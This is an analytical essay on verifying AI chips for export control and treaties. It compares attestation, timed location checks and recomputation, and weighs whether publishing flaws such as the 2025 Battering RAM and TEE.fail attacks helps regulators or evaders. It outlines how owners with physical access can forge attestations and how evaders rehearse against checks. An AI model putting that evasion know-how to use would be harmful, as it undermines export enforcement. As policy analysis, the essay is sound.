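# Publishing the Failures of AI Compute Verification: When Disclosure Helps the Regime and When It Helps Evaders

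## What compute verification is, and what it means for it to fail

Compute verification means checking claims about AI chips without relying on their owners' word. "Compute" is the field's term for processing power, and the chips are the specialised processors that developers use to train and run large AI models. For example, a government that licenses chips for export to Malaysia wants to know that they stayed there. Two rival states that had agreed to limit the training of large models would each want to know whether the other was complying.

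The verifier is the party that checks, and the prover is the party whose chips or workloads are checked. *Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 Oxford report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, points out that under some agreements a state has to be both. An evader is a prover or smuggler who breaks the rule while trying to pass the check.

Every check of this kind has weaknesses, and somebody eventually finds them. An academic or an engineer at the chip maker who finds one has to decide whom to tell. Publishing it may prompt a repair, but it may also give evaders a method they lacked. Which effect matters more depends on the kind of check, the sense in which it has failed, and how evaders decide whether to cheat.

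### Why chips

An AI model needs data, algorithms and compute. Data and algorithms can be copied onto a drive, and nobody can count the copies, whereas chips are physical objects. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) gives the usual argument for checking chips. Compute is detectable, because training a large model takes a lot of hardware in one place and a great deal of electricity. It is excludable, because a state can refuse to sell advanced chips. It is also quantifiable, because one can count the operations that went into training a model, and the count gives a rough idea of what the model can do. The European Union's AI Act uses that count to presume that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations.

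The concentrated supply chain also makes verification easier. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, note that one Dutch company, ASML, makes all the lithography machines for the most advanced chips, that TSMC in Taiwan fabricates almost all of those chips, and that three firms supply the high-bandwidth memory. A verifier who monitored a handful of factories could in principle track every new chip as it left the production line.

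These advantages may not last. Better algorithms achieve the same capability with fewer operations, and developers are learning to spread training over many sites, which makes it harder to detect. Existing rules also make little use of these advantages. Ansari found that the European Union, the United States and Britain all rely on figures that developers report about themselves, with no independent technical means of checking them.

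### The checks, and which of them exist

Physical inspection is the best-established verification method. An inspector visits a data centre, reads the serial numbers on a random sample of chips and compares them with the export records. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which enforces export controls, is responsible for these inspections. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) rates them as highly effective but too expensive for routine use on BIS's budget. Live video is a cheaper substitute with a precedent in nuclear monitoring. Another cheaper substitute, so far only proposed, is for BIS to name a chip at random and give its owner a day or two to ship it to a nearby US embassy or consulate.

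Location verification means confirming that an exported chip is at the location given in its licence. Avellar and Grunewald favour a method based on delay. A server at a known place sends the chip a challenge, the chip answers with a signature that only it can produce, and the server times the round trip. Because no signal travels faster than light, an answer within ten milliseconds means the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the firmware would cost under $1 million and the servers between $2.5 million and $12.5 million a year. They also say that evaders can defeat the method, and propose countermeasures. Location checks are already in use on a small scale. NVIDIA, the leading designer of AI chips, announced on 30 November 2026 that it would require specialist cloud providers outside the United States to use its location tool. The tool now covers over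 100,000 processors, while Koopmanschap and Barten cite a count of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. Congress may go further with the Chip Security Act, which Rehman notes in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026) is part of the negotiations over the annual defence bill.

Attestation is a signed statement from a chip about what it is and what it is running. The chip signs with a secret key that the manufacturer fuses into it at the factory. Attestation is usually paired with a trusted execution environment, a protected area of the processor meant to stay secure even from the machine's owner. Both are sold commercially, and cloud customers use them to keep their data from the company that hosts it. Verification is more demanding, because the owner is the suspect and has physical access to the chip for as long as he likes. Ansari therefore classes attestation for cloud security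 as near-term and attestation that could withstand a hostile state as a research project. Attacks published in 2025 supported that caution.

Workload monitoring means watching what the chips do. Cloud companies already log chip-hours, power draw and network use, mainly for billing. Ansari reports that software using such logs has distinguished AI training from other jobs with 95 per cent accuracy across ten model architectures, but that nobody has systematically tested it against a customer who is disguising the work. A stricter version would use a device to copy all the traffic entering and leaving a cluster of chips. The device exists as a schematic design in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026), a paper from one of the main machine-learning conferences.

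Recomputation of samples would tell a verifier the most. Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a 2026 working draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risk, describes how it could run:

1. Devices on the data centre's network cables turn the traffic into hashes, short fingerprints that commit the prover to the data without revealing it. The verifier stores the hashes and the prover keeps the data.
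2. Some time later the verifier picks hashes at random and demands the data behind them.
3. The prover feeds that data into a sealed set of computers inside its own facility, which compare it with the hashes and run the declared job again.
4. If the data is missing, or the result differs from the one on record, an investigation begins.

The sealed computers are the difficulty, because they must not leak the prover's secrets or give the verifier a false answer, even if the two sides are enemies. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, called computing infrastructure that both sides trust "a tall order". Cankaya would have each side bring its own machines and release a result only when the machines agree, but nobody has built the whole system.

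All five checks work only if the verifier knows the chips exist. Of the 20.2 million chips in the count, 15.7 million have a known corporate owner. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace much of the rest, but that roughly a million would remain unaccounted for. They compare the measures in eight proposals for international agreements and conclude that finding hidden chips is the hardest part, and the part that gets harder fastest as the amount of compute needed for a violation falls. An evader with undeclared chips does not need to exploit a flaw in attestation or recomputation.

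The checks in regular use in late 2026 serve export control and cloud security, and no AI treaty relies on them. Harack and colleagues judged that a treaty regulating what happens inside data centres was not verifiable at the time of writing, but would be after five years of serious effort. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, describes six largely independent layers of verification. Three are technical, and evaders could probably get around them until much more research is done. The other three are whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and espionage, which are available now, though nobody knows how well they would work.

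### Three ways to fail

When people say that a check has "failed" they can mean quite different things.

A design can have a weakness that someone notices by reading the plan for a check. Nobody depends on the check yet, so the discovery leads only to a redesign and some embarrassment. Cankaya published his draft hoping to provoke experts into correcting it, and he included questions for them throughout the text. Such corrections help an evader only if somebody builds the check without fixing the mistake.

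A deployed system can have a weakness, whether or not anyone has exploited it. The regulator keeps relying on the flawed check until somebody repairs it. Most of the hard choices about disclosure arise in this case, because the same facts help both those repairing the weakness and those trying to exploit it, and either may act first.

Verification can also fail because someone actually evades it. In March 2026, US prosecutors charged three men linked to the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle AI chips to China. According to Fortune (2026), the prosecutors allege that the scheme deceived a Commerce Department audit after the real servers were gone. If the allegation is right, the most trusted kind of check passed a site that it should have failed, and the deception didn't depend on an exotic chip flaw. The public learned of the alleged scheme from the indictment, which Avellar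 and Grunewald have since used to advise inspectors on what to look for.

A verifier cannot tell from outside whether a weakness has never been used or is being used successfully, because neither case triggers an alarm.

A check can also fail by flagging a party that has complied. Cankaya gives the example of a hash mismatch, which could come from an evader, a stray cosmic ray, or a bug in the comparison software. The agreement will collapse under false alarms if the verifier treats every mismatch as a violation, but if it dismisses them, evaders can pass off their violations as errors.

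### The covert adversary

A check does not have to be perfect. How good it has to be depends on who is trying to beat it. Cryptographers long worked with two models of a dishonest participant. A semi-honest participant follows the protocol but tries to learn more than it should from the messages it sees, while a malicious one will do anything. Protocols that defend only against the first are efficient but often naive, and those that defend against the second are less efficient. *Security Against Covert Adversaries* (Aumann and Lindell, 2007) added a model between the two, in which a participant is willing to cheat in any way but does not want to be caught.

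In compute verification, a covert adversary is an evader who cheats only if the chance of being caught is low enough. The description fits a chip smuggler, and a government that has signed a treaty and wants to keep its benefits. It excludes a state that openly abandons the agreement and expels the inspectors. No check can stop such a state, although everyone will know about the breach.

Cankaya states the condition under which a covert adversary stays honest. Write *p* for the chance of detection, *C* for the cost of being caught and *G* for the gain from cheating. The threat of detection deters cheating when

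*p* × *C* > *G*.

Suppose a reseller could make $20 million by diverting a shipment of chips, and getting caught would cost him $100 million in fines, lost business and whatever he would pay to stay out of prison. The expected penalty exceeds his gain if the chance of detection is above 20 per cent. If that chance falls from 30 per cent to 10 per cent, the expected penalty falls from $30 million to $10 million, and diversion becomes profitable on average.

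The formula assumes that the cheat keeps his gain even when caught. *ECO/CPO-DAG* (2026), a paper on accountability in supply chains, gives the algebra for this case and for the one in which the authorities take the gain back. In the second case, the reseller loses $100 million if caught and gains $20 million only if he is not, so the break-even chance of being caught drops to one in six, or about 17 per cent. For AI, the cheat usually keeps the gain, so the higher break-even chance applies. Chips that have reached a country outside the regulator's jurisdiction are rarely recovered, and nobody can erase a laboratory's knowledge of a model it has trained.

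Now suppose the verifier thinks the chance of detection is 30 per cent and sees no reason to spend more on inspections, while the reseller has tried out a trick in private and thinks the chance is 10 per cent. The reseller cheats, because deterrence depends on the chance the evader believes in. Suppose instead that a researcher discovers a flaw that cuts the true chance to 10 per cent, but the reseller has never heard of it and still believes the chance is 30 per cent. The broken check will keep him honest as long as he doesn't know about the flaw.

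The true chance of detection still matters because it determines how many cheaters get caught. The verifier's belief about that chance matters because it determines whether anyone adds a second check or looks for the fault. A disclosure can change the evader's and the verifier's beliefs by different amounts, and most of the argument over publishing is about which will change more.

Cankaya gives a reason to think evaders may be better informed than the verifier. They can build a replica of the verification equipment, practise on it in secret so that the verifier gets no warning, and use on the real system only what has worked reliably. But a covert evader has to succeed every time, which gives the verifier an advantage when it samples jobs at random. If the verifier re-runs 2 per cent of all jobs, and a violation takes a hundred of them, the chance that at least one is sampled is 87 per cent.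 That figure is the chance of detection only if the re-run always recognises a forbidden job. If an evader has found a flaw that fools the re-run every time, the chance falls to zero, and only the other layers of verification can catch the violation.

Ambiguous alarms also weaken deterrence. If the verifier in the earlier example detects 30 per cent of diversions, but the owner successfully blames a malfunction in half of those cases, the chance of being caught and penalised falls to 15 per cent, and diversion is profitable for the reseller again. Evidence that outsiders can check for themselves strengthens deterrence because it makes violations harder to explain away. *Verifiable Privacy-Preserving Computing* (2023), a survey of cryptographic methods, describes protocols in which an honest party who catches a cheat can produce a certificate of the cheating without exposing anyone's private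 data.

These calculations fit smugglers better than states. They assume a single decision by someone who cares only about the average outcome, and nobody knows how much a government would gain from a covert lead in AI, or lose if rivals discovered it. The direction of the argument holds even where the numbers are guesses.

### What a finder can do

Someone who finds a weakness has five broad options, which differ in who learns how to exploit it and who learns only that the check is weak.

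| Option | Who gets the method | Who learns that the check is weak |
|---|---|---|
| Full disclosure | Everyone, at once | Everyone, at once |
| Coordinated disclosure | The party that can repair the flaw, then the public after an agreed delay | The same people in the same order |
| Tiered access | Vetted people who need the details | Those people, and the public too if the finder announces it |
| Warning without method | At most the party that can repair the flaw | Everyone, including how serious the flaw is |
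| Silence | Nobody | Nobody |

In coordinated disclosure, the embargo is the delay before publication. How long it should last depends on repair time, which runs from the discovery of the flaw until the check works again. The check may be restored by a patch, new hardware, or extra inspections that compensate for the flaw without fixing it.

Software companies developed most of these practices, which fit compute verification awkwardly because the computer's owner may not want a flaw fixed. The owner is the likely victim of a flaw in a web browser and wants the patch, but may benefit from a flaw in a chip's attestation and so may delay installing a fix. The problem is worse between rival states, because the natural recipient of a confidential report could be the prover's own chip industry, and telling it under embargo would mean telling the evader first.

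If someone finds a flaw and doesn't disclose it, neither the verifier's beliefs nor the evader's change. This is fine if the evader doesn't know about the flaw but disastrous if he does, and the finder can seldom tell whether he knows.

Anyone looking back at a disclosure and wondering whether it did good can ask four questions about it.

Flaws differ in whether they can be repaired and how quickly. An agency can send more inspectors within weeks, but Ansari cites an estimate that chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop new on-chip mechanisms, and that it would take about four more years before enough chips in the world carried them. A 90-day embargo therefore does little for a flaw that only new hardware can fix.

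If the likely evaders already knew about a failure, they learned nothing from its publication, and the verifier was the main one to learn from it. Evidence of what evaders knew tends to be thin because they do not publish, and it often surfaces years later in a court file or an archive.

A regulator who learns of a flaw from the newspaper has no head start on an evader who reads the same newspaper, so it matters whom the finder tells and in what order. The order also shows who the finder thought could fix the flaw, and finders are sometimes wrong about that.

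After a check fails, the regime may repair it, back it up with another check, abandon it, or change nothing. Publishing a flaw in a working check lowers evaders' estimate of their chance of being caught, unless they already knew about the flaw. The verifier's response is supposed to compensate for this, so there is no compensation if the verifier does nothing.

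## Processor attestation, 2025: a published flaw that makers would not patch

Attestation promises a verifier more than any other check already built into commercial chips, because it needs no visit and reveals none of the owner's data. Nertney (2023), in *Confidential Compute on NVIDIA Hopper H100*, describes how it works on the H100, the first NVIDIA processor with full support for it:

1. NVIDIA destroys every copy of the chip's secret key except the one inside the chip, and keeps a matching public key that lets it recognise the chip's signature.
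2. Whoever wants to check the chip sends it a fresh random number, so that the owner cannot replay an old answer.
3. The chip returns a signed report containing that number and measurements of its firmware and settings.
4. An NVIDIA service confirms that the signature comes from a genuine chip, that NVIDIA has not revoked the chip's certificate, and that the measurements match the approved ones.

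If the report passes, the verifier knows it is dealing with a real H100 running approved firmware. Some governance proposals would extend this to the AI model itself. *Beyond Training* (2026), a taxonomy of ways to regulate AI systems in use, describes a version that would let a third party confirm that a particular model on a particular protected machine produced a given output. It suggests that companies could comply with a mandate for this within two or three years by adapting existing protected servers. That would appeal to a regulator with few inspectors. But Ansari complains that policy proposals tend to invoke attestation and trusted execution environments without asking which attackers they can withstand.

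The H100 also relies on a protected area provided by the server's central processor, which is usually made by Intel or AMD. Nertney lists "basic physical attacks" among the threats that NVIDIA's design resists and "sophisticated" ones among those it does not, and leaves the protection of data in the server's main memory to the processor makers. NVIDIA therefore depended partly on Intel and AMD to keep its promise about physical attacks. But their threat models, which set out the attackers a product is meant to withstand, exclude anyone who actively tampers with the hardware.

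### Three disclosures in four weeks

In autumn 2025 three academic projects, Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail, showed that someone with physical possession of a server could defeat its protection and obtain false attestations that passed the standard checks.

Researchers at KU Leuven in Belgium and the British universities of Birmingham and Durham developed the Battering RAM attack. They told Intel and AMD about it in February 2025 and published on 30 September, according to SecurityWeek's *Battering RAM Attack Breaks Intel and AMD Security Tech With $50 Device*, so the embargo lasted at least seven months. Both companies issued advisories on the day of publication. With their paper, the researchers released everything others would need to reproduce the work, and they confirmed that no software or firmware update could remove the weakness.

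WireTap, from Georgia Tech and Purdue University, appeared on the same day and concerned an older generation of Intel servers. The researchers also tried their result on services that depended on attestation, including Secret Network, a blockchain service that keeps its users' data private by admitting only protected machines. They gained access to its test network with a false attestation.

Four weeks later, on 28 October, the WireTap group and a company called Synkhronix published TEE.fail, which extended the earlier result to current Intel and AMD servers. It also affected NVIDIA's attestation, which depends on the central processor. The researchers had told Intel in April, NVIDIA in June and AMD in August, according to Cybersecurity Help's *TEE.Fail attack exposes secrets in Intel and AMD secure enclaves*. CyberInsider reported that the operators of affected services also heard before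 publication. SecurityWeek noted that the researchers again released design material.

In its response, *TEE.fail* (2025), Intel thanked the researchers by name and said their paper "does not change Intel's previous out of scope statement" on such attacks. AMD had already said in *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* (2025) that it planned no mitigations for Battering RAM because the attack fell outside its published threat model. In October, AMD repeated that position for TEE.fail and thanked the researchers for taking part in coordinated disclosure.

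NVIDIA's position is less clear. All three companies acknowledged the TEE.fail findings, and Cybersecurity Help reported that NVIDIA was preparing a public statement. Calling the attack out of scope would have been more awkward for NVIDIA than for the other two, because Nertney's 2023 description of the basic physical attacks that the H100 was supposed to resist appears broad enough to cover TEE.fail.

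The makers do repair other flaws in the same products, which suggests that these replies were not simply negligence. CISPA, a German research centre, also reported a different AMD weakness, StackWarp, confidentially, and AMD shipped a patch. BadRAM, a 2024 attack by some of the Battering RAM researchers, is a closer comparison. It also needed special equipment, yet Intel and AMD responded with software fixes, as KU Leuven pointed out. So the makers have been willing to act against a hardware attack when software could stop it. The 2025 weakness lay in the design of the processors themselves, which was a commercial choice. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey of the two fields, describes a trend towards protections that barely slow the machine down but are less resistant to physical attack.

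An embargo normally ends when the maker releases a patch or misses a deadline. These embargoes ended when each processor maker issued a few paragraphs instead. The advance notice was mainly useful to services that relied on attestation, because they could change whom they let in.

### The owner as suspect

The makers' position is reasonable for the customers they had in mind. A hospital that rents a server from a large cloud company worries about hackers, other tenants and perhaps a dishonest administrator. It does not expect the company to attack its own machines. *Proof of Cloud* (2025), a proposal for tying attestations to known data centres, treats the data centre as a neutral third party because it would lose far more in reputation and future revenue than it could gain by attacking its own hardware.

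This is the deterrence condition from the previous section, *p* × *C* > *G*, with a very large *C* and a small *G*. Suppose a cloud company could gain $1 million by spying on a customer but would lose $1 billion in business if anyone found out. Any chance of exposure above one in a thousand would then deter it. Now suppose a state values a secret training run at $5 billion and expects discovery to cost it $10 billion. The chance of exposure would have to exceed one half to deter the state. The figures are invented, but they illustrate why a server with this flaw can be safe enough for the hospital and still be useless to the treaty inspector.

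The chance of exposure may also be lower when the owner is the attacker. The Battering RAM researchers say their attack can leave no trace. In a well-run commercial data centre, an outsider would still have to get past guards and cameras, and several people would probably know. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a forum post by an employee of Ritual, which is building a blockchain on this technology, makes that point in favour of the large cloud companies. But the guards work for the owner and will open the door if ordered to, so the verifier has to hope that someone involved reports the attack.

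After Battering RAM, Intel advised customers to physically protect their devices. A cloud company can do that, but a verifier can do it only by stationing its own people or sensors in the prover's building, an expense that attestation was supposed to avoid.

Some people inside the industry never expected the technology to remove the need to trust the host. The forum post quotes Dionna Glaze, who worked on attestation at Google, as saying that its purpose is "making compelled disclosure of customer data technically too expensive". On that view, attestation protects a cloud company's customers from governments and rogue staff, with the company's cooperation. Compute verification needs protection against the company itself, and perhaps the government behind it. A flaw that Intel and AMD can correctly place outside their threat models is therefore close to the worst kind for a verification regime.

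### What changed afterwards

Of the services, blockchain networks reacted most visibly. Many had let strangers join with their own machines so long as the attestation passed, which put them closer to a verifier's situation than to a cloud customer's. WireTap advised them to stop admitting arbitrary participants. By the time of the Ritual post, every network that had published a response either already restricted who could operate machines or had added restrictions. Secret Network, for instance, now automatically admits machines hosted on Microsoft's cloud, because Microsoft signs for them, while other machines need a place on an approved list or a vote.

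Secret and three other networks also announced work on a registry in which human witnesses confirm which provider holds a given server. The registry was at an early stage when the Ritual author wrote, and checking every processor by hand does not scale. Intel had specified a more automatic method, in which an operator signs a statement that it controls a particular processor, but had not yet shipped the tools for it, and AMD had announced no equivalent. *TEE Anchor* (2026), an academic response from September, proposes a similar scheme in which a trusted organisation vouches for its own machines. It assumes that attackers cannot physically reach them.

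These measures all tell the relying party who has the machine. A bank needs to know that when it chooses a cloud provider, but it does little for a verifier, who already knows who has the machine and distrusts them for that reason. An endorsement would help against a smuggler who pretended that his servers were in a reputable data centre, but not against the data centre's owner.

The makers' guidance has become clearer. Intel (2026), a technical paper first issued in November 2025 and revised the following April, includes a table showing what the company's memory protections cover. Intel promises protection against software attacks in every case. It offers only partial protection of secrecy against physical attacks, and partial or no protection against physical tampering, depending on the mode. Anyone drafting a verification agreement can now cite the paper for these limits.

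Chips that can resist tampering by their owners are still at the research stage. The Ritual author describes an effort to build open hardware of this kind, and one component alone is a four-year programme. The existing flaw will remain in the affected servers for as long as they are in use.

Designers of verification systems have had mixed responses. One of the requirements in Cankaya's draft is "no single chain of trust", and trusted execution environments are his main example of what to avoid. He thinks it unlikely that rival states would trust commercial makers to resist foreign governments, or even the makers' own. His system therefore treats a processor as untrusted, even after an inspection, unless the relying party made and assembled it at home. It also requires continuous monitoring of who enters the data centre and which devices they touch. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without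 Mutually Trusted Processors* also avoids relying on attestation by the AI chips, and instead uses a record of the traffic entering and leaving the data centre.

Redundancy of this kind makes results more reliable but data harder to keep secret, as the Ritual author explains. If several parties run the same job, one honest machine is enough to expose a false result, but any machine that sees the data could leak it. This is why Cankaya needs sealed rooms as well as several sets of computers.

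The doubts behind this turn in design predate the 2025 disclosures. In 2024, Scher and Thiergart were sceptical that rival states could find hardware they both trusted. The disclosures made that scepticism much easier to defend, but they did not persuade everyone. *PAL*M* (January 2026), a scheme for proving properties of AI models, assumes that the attacker controls the host machine, but it treats physical attacks as out of scope. *Beyond Training* still relied on protected servers in September.

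Ansari argues that governance hardware should be tamper-evident rather than tamper-proof, as in international nuclear inspections. An owner may be able to break in, but the inspector should be able to tell. The 2025 results make that standard more sensible but also harder to meet. If the chip's own report can look normal after an attack, the evidence of tampering has to come from elsewhere, such as a seal, a camera or a guard whom the owner does not employ.

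### Whether publication helped

The case for publishing is that people were relying on protection they did not have. The makers' exclusions were public, but probably few users of attestation had read the documents closely. Quieter warnings had achieved little. The Ritual author wrote about the gap in June 2024 and spoke about it at a conference that November. A working group that included people at Google then formed to address it, but gradually stopped work as several members moved on. After researchers got a real service's test network to accept a false attestation, the services that still admitted strangers began to restrict entry, which is fairly good evidence that a demonstration prompts action when arguments have not.

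However, the researchers published working designs for exploiting a flaw that nobody was going to repair. Coordinated disclosure usually keeps a flaw secret to allow time for a patch, but that reason for secrecy did not apply here. Publication most helped chip resellers and small cloud companies, which probably could not have found the weakness themselves and can use what they learned for as long as the hardware stays in service. A well-funded state laboratory could probably have found it without help, and may have done so earlier.

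No public evidence shows that anyone other than the researchers has used the attack. The Hacker News (2025) reported no sign of use outside the laboratory when TEE.fail was released, and the Ritual author's later survey of affected networks lists only the researchers' own tests. If I were a verifier, I would not take much comfort from this.

 An owner who attacks his own server has no reason to report it, and the attestation he sends looks valid.

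The researchers published both proof that false attestations pass and the means of producing them. Both readings treat this as a single act, but the researchers could have published the proof alone. The services seem to have needed only the proof, and the makers, who needed the details, had them months before the public did. Withholding the designs would have made it harder for other researchers to check the result, and perhaps easier for the makers to play it down. But because there was no patch to test and no prospect of one, the case for releasing the full designs looks weaker here than it does for an ordinary software flaw.

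Publishing the flaw did little immediate damage to compute verification, because no AI treaty relied on attestation. Designers of verification systems learned about the weakness while they could still plan around it. The damage would grow if a regime began to accept attestations from the servers now in use, since the published attack designs would still work against them.

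## Location checks on exported AI chips: public methods and secret trackers

When researchers broke attestation in 2025, nobody was using it to enforce export rules. Location checks are closer to being used that way. On 30 November 2026 NVIDIA announced that it would require them for some foreign customers, and Congress is close to requiring a location check, or a substitute for one, on advanced AI chips exported from the United States. A flaw found in these checks now could undermine enforcement.

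American authorities have also put trackers in chip shipments without telling the buyers. Anyone can criticise the published method behind the timed check that most specialists favour, whereas a hidden tracker depends on secrecy. Comparing the two gives some idea of how useful secrecy is.

### What a delay can prove

A chip that answers a timed challenge within 10 milliseconds is at most 1,500 kilometres from the server. A circle of that radius around a server in Singapore includes Kuala Lumpur and Jakarta but not mainland China, which is nearly 2,000 kilometres away at its closest point. Signals in real cables travel slower than light in a vacuum and rarely take the straightest route, so the chip is usually much closer than 1,500 kilometres.

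A slow answer proves much less, because a response that takes 20 milliseconds shows only that the chip is within 3,000 kilometres of the server. The chip could be in Guangzhou, or in the building next door on a congested network. Since the check can confirm only that a chip is near a server, not that it is somewhere else, the verifier needs servers close to where the chips are supposed to be and has to treat a failed check as a reason to investigate.

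Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports a successful demonstration of a location check on NVIDIA's H100 chips, using rented Google servers at known locations as reference points. The check does not reveal exactly where a chip is or what data it is processing, which makes it easier for honest customers to accept.

The method can be public because knowing how it works does not make a signal travel faster. But the answer has to come from the right chip, so the check, like attestation, also depends on the chip's signing key staying secret.

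### How many chips get through

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, and nobody knows how many have gone there anyway. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026), an interview with a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), cites an estimate of more than 450,000 for 2024 and 2025 combined. That is enough for one or two of the largest AI supercomputers of early 2026.

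The firm evidence is much smaller. Prosecutors and journalists have exposed a little over ten smuggling schemes, and researchers have used statistical models to estimate the total from them. The estimate depends on what share of smuggling they think remains hidden. If half is hidden, the total is twice the known amount, and if nine-tenths is hidden, it is ten times the known amount.

FDD Action (2026), a Washington advocacy group's endorsement of the Chip Security Act, cites a Financial Times finding that smugglers took over $1 billion of controlled NVIDIA chips into China in three months of 2025. At an assumed $30,000 each, that is about 11,000 chips a month, compared with about 19,000 implied by the larger estimate. Both figures are rough, but they suggest a trade on a similar scale.

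NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, was slow to accept that its chips were being smuggled. In 2025 he said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion", according to Transformer. *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) quotes him telling the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026, "I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it". NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) describes this as his first acknowledgement of smuggling. By then the indictments and press investigations had made his earlier claim hard to defend.

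### From a voluntary tool to a legal duty

NVIDIA now requires "neoclouds" outside the United States, companies whose main business is renting out AI chips, to use its location tool, Fleet Intelligence. TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Makes GPU Location Checks Mandatory for Non-US AI Cloud Providers* reports that the tool had been largely optional. However, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* relayed an earlier report that cloud companies in the region had to join a monitoring programme to become official partners. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) describes the tool as combining data from the servers with signal delay to locate chips.

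NVIDIA presents Fleet Intelligence as a tool that lets customers verify the identity and location of their own products for audits by BIS, the export-control bureau. The customer being checked therefore helps run the check. The tool covered about 100,000 chips when it was announced, fewer than a quarter of the number that smugglers may have taken to China in two years. Most of the chips' owners had volunteered, so the tool is still largely untested on owners who do not want to be checked.

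A chip's location also doesn't show who is using it. A chip in Malaysia can pass its location check while a company in Shanghai rents it. TechPowerUp explains that since 19 November, exporters have needed a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre that supplies large amounts of compute to companies in restricted countries.

The Chip Security Act would write location checks into law. Senator Tom Cotton introduced it in May 2025, and Representatives Bill Huizenga and Bill Foster led a bipartisan group behind the House version. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved an amended text in March 2026 by 42 votes to 0, according to The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act* (2025). On 3 December, Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to attach it and two other chip bills to the annual defence bill. Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026)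 reported that Scott's approval was the last one needed and that the text could appear within days.

The sponsors argue that BIS cannot keep up with smuggling on this scale by existing means. Senator Elizabeth Warren, who supports the bill but is not a sponsor, told the December hearing that any chip leaving the country "should be tagged so we can tell what country it goes to". Tagging every exported chip would go somewhat further than the bill, which also allows audits and company assurances.

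The chip industry has doubted that the checks would work. In July 2025 the Semiconductor Industry Association and other trade groups called the tracking requirements "burdensome" and asked for a full technical review before any legislation. In March 2026 the association called them "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Foster later said that NVIDIA, a member of the association, had privately told him that tracking was feasible. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), he recalled the company's representatives saying "yeah, of course we can do this", though they never put it in writing. NVIDIA did not respond to requests for comment.

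It is difficult to argue that location checks are infeasible now that NVIDIA has made its own tool compulsory for some customers. A better objection is that they are untested, since a demonstration and a voluntary programme provide little evidence of how the checks will hold up against someone with millions of dollars at stake. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO 2026) estimated that the cost to private companies would be below the legal threshold for an expensive mandate.

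China's authorities object to the controls as a whole. In July, when the three bills were heading for the defence bill, the Chinese embassy in Washington warned of "arbitrary disruption and damage" to supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). Chinese officials had also questioned the security of NVIDIA's processors in 2025, and the company replied that its chips contained no "kill switches" or backdoors. Transformer points out that timed location checks don't require either one. But NVIDIA's worry is commercial, since foreign buyers who distrust its chips may buy from Huawei even if their distrust has no technical basis.

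### Publishing weaknesses by category

CSET's *Tracking AI Chips* (September 2026), by Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen, compared five categories of location check: physical inspections, inspections by post, video inspections, inventory software, and geolocation. Geolocation includes satellite positioning, inference from the networks a chip connects to, and the timed challenge, which the study calls ping-based location verification. The study judged each method by whether it was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable.

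Only physical inspections and the timed challenge met all four criteria. Every other method failed on security, and some also failed on verifiability or accuracy. This assessment is less favorable than that of Avellar and Grunewald, who had suggested live video and mailing chips to an embassy as cheaper substitutes for a visit.

The researchers then simulated more than 10 million scenarios to compare the cost of the two remaining methods with the number of diverted chips each should detect. Physical inspections did not find more diverted chips per dollar than the timed challenge in any scenario. Because the result held across so many scenarios, it probably does not depend on a single guess about costs, but it still comes from a model. Feldgoise told Tavenner that nobody can know exactly how much smuggling the checks would deter, and that the timed challenge has serious limitations. CSET recommends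 the timed challenge despite these limitations, with inspectors to follow up the leads.

The study states that it dwells on these limitations because they had received too little attention and policymakers should understand them before deciding whether to require the checks. Its summary names the categories that fall short and the criteria they miss but doesn't explain how to exploit the gaps, which makes it close to a warning without method for a whole field instead of a single product.

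Lawmakers had good reason to distinguish between the options. But *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026), a June version of the act, lists on-site audits or inventories, periodic assurances from trusted companies, and timed location checks as acceptable mechanisms. (It calls the assurances "attestations", but they come from a company, not a chip.) In December Faisal still described the act as requiring "location tracking or inventory monitoring", although CSET had by then judged that inventory software was not secure enough. Commerce could still reject inventory software when it writes the rules, and CSET advises allowing only methods that meet all four criteria.

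Smugglers probably learned very little from the ranking. They already have a fair idea of which checks to fear, and knowing that a category scored badly on security does not give them a technique for evading it. The ranking would help them if the rules let each exporter choose any method on the list, because a dishonest exporter could then pick the weakest. CSET recommends letting companies choose at first, but only among the methods that pass. So most of the harm publication could do depends on whether the regulator acts on the findings.

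### Trackers in the shipments

Reuters reported in August 2025 that American authorities had secretly placed location trackers in some shipments of AI chips. Two people with direct knowledge of the practice told Reuters that investigators used the trackers only on selected shipments they thought likely to end up in China. The shipments included servers made by Dell and Super Micro. Dell said it was not aware of any government initiative to put trackers in its products.

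American investigators had used trackers for decades on other export-controlled goods, such as aircraft parts. They tracked the chips to gather evidence against the people diverting them. In a verification system, by contrast, the prover knows about the check and has to pass it.

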